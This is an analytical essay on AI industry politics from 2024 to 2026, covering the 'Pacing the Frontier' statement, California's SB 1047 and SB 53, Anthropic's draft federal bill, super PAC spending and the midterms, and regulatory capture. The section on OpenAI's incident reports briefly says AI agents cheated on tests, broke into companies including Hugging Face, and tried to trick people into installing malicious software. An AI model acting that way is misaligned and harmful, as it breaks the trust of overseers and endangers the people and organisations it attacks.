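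Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. None of them asked for an immediate slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

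They didn't agree on much beyond that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of the comments they published with their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

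The statement didn't commit any company to pause, run a test or publish anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), but OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That may help explain why the employees asked so much of the government and nothing of their employers, though it doesn't make their signatures insincere.

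Competition is a good reason for a company not to stop work alone, but a weaker reason to wait for the US government before doing anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote when signing that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. By December Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, which set out what legislation should contain and the steps Anthropic had already taken on its own (Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*).

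A week after the statement was published, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). After the midterms, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* described President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding regulation of AI.

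### OpenAI's 19 incident reports

OpenAI took a more concrete step by publishing cases of its agents misbehaving. Fortune reported that the company had disclosed 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Such reports are embarrassing, and outsiders could hardly have learned of most of these cases otherwise.

Disclosures like these gave politicians specific incidents to cite. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws cited reports of agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Gottheimer also mentioned break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in his statement.

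But a company that reports on itself chooses what to report and when. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected the break-in, contained it and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. Australia waited about three months to hear about the Medicare breach. Under its safety policy, OpenAI would pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of danger, but the company wrote that threshold and decides whether a model has met it. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have crossed the threshold, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it did.

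House Democratic committee leaders have since asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026)). A company can ignore this request or interpret "incident" narrowly.

Voluntary disclosure may also become rarer as Congress pays more attention. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible legal advice, but a company that follows it may promise and publish less. A legal duty to report would at least apply equally to cautious and candid companies.

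### What developers asked for in California

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed Wiener's bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe rather than penalise them beforehand for an inadequate safety plan. Wiener made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Governor Gavin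 Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it covered only the biggest models and could give people false confidence.

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the legislature passed it. OpenAI didn't, and asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements.

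Anthropic looks more cooperative than its competitors, but it gave up little by supporting regulation. It said itself that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. On SB 1047, its amendments removed some of the state's power to act before anybody was hurt, which is when a safety rule would be most useful. The amendments were still defensible, because officials in 2024 knew little about what a good safety plan looked like and might have enforced a bad one.

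### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By October 2026, members of Congress had several rival plans for regulating AI. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a bill that the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, and the FRONTIER Act, which also has a sponsor from each party.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in confidence. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required organisations that evaluate models to hold a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. That would be hard to prove before release, when the company holds most of the evidence.

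The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This is a point in favour of openness, since outsiders found a problem and got a promise to fix it very soon after they could read the text, though Anthropic might have fixed the wording anyway.

In November, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, released a new version of the bill that would set a federal minimum and add a category for catastrophic risks from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

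### Campaign money and Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investors at Andreessen Horowitz and others. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily against politicians the cryptocurrency industry disliked.

Public First Action is on the other side. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026 (Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*) and by September had given $40 million in total that year (The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*). Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which wants tighter limits on campaign money, said he would prefer that neither group existed. As long as both do, he would rather some of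 the money supported regulation.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had written the RAISE Act, which requires leading developers to publish their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. The attack helped him at first by making him better known and letting him present himself as the candidate the industry feared (Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). An affiliate of Public First Action spent money to support him, while Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher.

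The money may have decided the race, but Lasher was also a protégé of the retiring congressman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) points out that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry beat one advocate of regulation and got another. The spending may still have deterred other legislators who saw what happened to Bores from writing AI bills, though nobody can count how many.

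The network's choices became harder to explain after that. It spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and it endorsed Gottheimer, who had backed "Pacing the Frontier". Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Employees therefore have some influence over their company's politics, at least when they object in large numbers, though they may have less as individuals. OpenAI fired three people that autumn, and one of them said he thought it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

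The industry has also tried to show that it has popular support. Transformer reported that Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, promoted a list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on ads to collect the names. The supporters may be real and sincere, but presenting such a list as a spontaneous movement is astroturfing, which David Sacks had accused safety donors of.

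### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several of the AI industry's largest donors had mostly backed the losing side. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, and the candidate it backed lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

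This is only weak evidence that AI money backfires. Leading the Future and Public First had both mostly stopped supporting candidates by then. The Intercept analyzed election records and found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races (HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Republicans also lost in many places where AI was hardly an issue. Both networks had backed candidates in the primaries who went on to win.

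Polls gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But when The New York Times and Siena asked people before the election to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named either one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The exit poll probably overstates AI's importance, because people readily agree that something mattered when a pollster suggests it. The Times/Siena poll understates it, because a voter's second or third concern can also affect a vote.

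Irwin, Hashim and Ford think AI mattered mostly through other issues, such as the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). WilmerHale's analysis is similar. Candidates in both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Coalition builders want to start from these concerns, but the concerns are not a mandate for research on controlling advanced models. The local votes against data centres were also more concentrated than the total suggests, since 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026).

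The result makes hearings much more likely than laws. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how companies test and monitor their models, and whether staff and leadership changes have weakened the federal testing institute. In the National Law Review's view, Congress is now far less likely to override state AI laws. Trump can still veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House even if every Democrat voted to override.

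### How scholars tell capture from lobbying

Some definitions of capture are too broad to be much use here. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. By that definition, it would count as capture whenever ControlAI got an MP to sign its statement.

Wei and colleagues use a more helpful test, based on both industry influence and harm to the public interest. Applying it requires knowing who gained from a policy, how they got it and what the public lost.

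The classic theory, in which strict rules keep out competitors, doesn't fit SB 1047 or SB 53 well, because both exempt small developers from the main duties. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that it fits advanced AI, because a training run that costs a billion dollars already keeps most newcomers out. Another described a situation closer to SB 53, in which a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because such a law costs it almost nothing and forces competitors to catch up. The public may still benefit if the company's existing practice is good.

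Companies can exert influence directly, through meetings, donations and jobs for former officials, or indirectly, through universities and the press. They can also set the agenda, and some of the experts worried that when developers publish their own safety policies, they determine what officials later consider reasonable regulation. That puts safety teams in an odd position, because writing a good internal policy is part of their job. Wei and colleagues found that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

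The hardest part of proving capture is establishing what is in the public interest. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most agreed on preventing harm, but far fewer mentioned innovation, competition or privacy. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 counts as capture only if the bill would have been good for Californians and the companies' lobbying caused the veto, and neither is certain.

None of the cases from 2024 to 2026 clearly meets both conditions. Anthropic's draft hasn't become law, and beating Bores didn't change a policy. The best candidate is the continued lack of a binding federal law on the safety of the most capable models. Most voters want AI regulated, but much of the industry has spent years resisting such rules, and Congress still hasn't passed any. Most of the experts feared this outcome. But Trump has his own reasons for opposing these laws, and capture through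 inaction is hard to prove because there is no text to examine.

Groups other than AI developers could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies also have incomes to protect. A regulator could end up shielding them from competition in the name of safety.

### Whether safety fears concentrate the industry

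Matthew Petti made the libertarian version of the charge in Reason in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Petti thinks it's no coincidence that the loudest warnings come from inside AI companies. In his account, the companies' leaders and their fiercest critics share an almost religious belief that superintelligence is coming, and this belief leads both groups to support rules that would give an unaccountable monopoly control of the technology. He argues that if governments banned research outside their control, the public would understand AI less and would lack the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

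His main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety. In the more hopeful one, the US government merges the leading AI projects under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend this as a plan, so it is weak evidence of what safety advocates are asking for.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered a wider set of cynics in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He makes three arguments, the first of which is that experts with no commercial interest in AI are just as worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and 72% wanted safety research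 to have higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, also give such warnings, and Hinton left Google to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

Alexander's second argument is that the founders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating superintelligence strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of an arms race and his hope that developers would cooperate. An adviser he hired proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei's recent essays on pacing seem to continue this line of thinking, which makes it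 hard to believe he invented the danger to raise Anthropic's share price.

Alexander also thinks a corporate plot of this kind would be incredibly stupid. Telling customers and politicians that your product may kill them does seem like a strange way to sell it. But the warnings haven't obviously hurt Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

These arguments are a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the companies are lying, but not to Petti, who thinks they are sincere. A sincere person can still propose a rule that happens to suit their company, and may find it easier to believe in the rule for that reason. A coalition of leading developers that agrees on how fast to develop AI could prevent a disaster, but it could also work as a cartel, and we can't tell which it would be from when Amodei first thought of it.

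For example, Anthropic didn't sign a 2026 open letter supporting models that anyone can download. It replied that it had never called for a ban on them, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model (Willison (2026)). Anthropic has reasonable security concerns about distillation, but it would also gain financially if competitors could no longer copy Claude cheaply.

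Petti's argument is strongest against rules of that sort, which limit who may build or share a model, and weaker against testing and reporting rules that apply only to the biggest developers. The US government's restrictions in 2026 also fell on the market leaders. Nolan reports that the government had two Anthropic models suspended for several weeks and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. If the two companies have captured the government, that has given them little protection. But the government acted with few clear rules and little transparency, which fits Petti's other complaint, that fear of AI leads to secrecy.

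### Four tests for a developer

Because founders' motives can't be observed, it makes more sense to judge companies by what they do, starting with whether they disclose their political money and draft bills. Companies could publish every draft they send to a legislator on the day they send it. Anthropic's bill fails this test because the public saw it only after a leak. Build American AI can run ads about political issues without naming its donors. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger transparency rules and more access to policymaking for civil society groups, which would help outsiders notice a bad clause before it becomes law.

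A company should also support rules that bind it. One test is what the company would have had to do differently last year if the rule had been in force. SB 53 would probably have required Anthropic to change very little. A company should also keep supporting a rule once it becomes likely. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses the whole industry of this sort of reversal. People can change their minds for good reasons, but they should explain what changed.

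Accepting outside scrutiny is harder to fake. METR estimated in November that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research. The estimate alarmed many people in AI policy, and outsiders need findings like it. OpenAI has agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. The value of this arrangement depends on whether the evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether the company can end their access when they do.

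The last test is whether a company leaves the biggest decisions to bodies that answer to the public. OpenAI fails this test when it alone decides whether a model has reached its own "critical" threshold, and consulting the public about how a chatbot should behave doesn't make up for that. A developer would pass if it supported a law letting a regulator stop a release, with a standard of proof the regulator could realistically meet and a right for the company to appeal. The developer would then have to accept some decisions it thought were wrong. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon is a reason to put clear legal limits on the power to stop releases, but not a reason to leave that power with companies.
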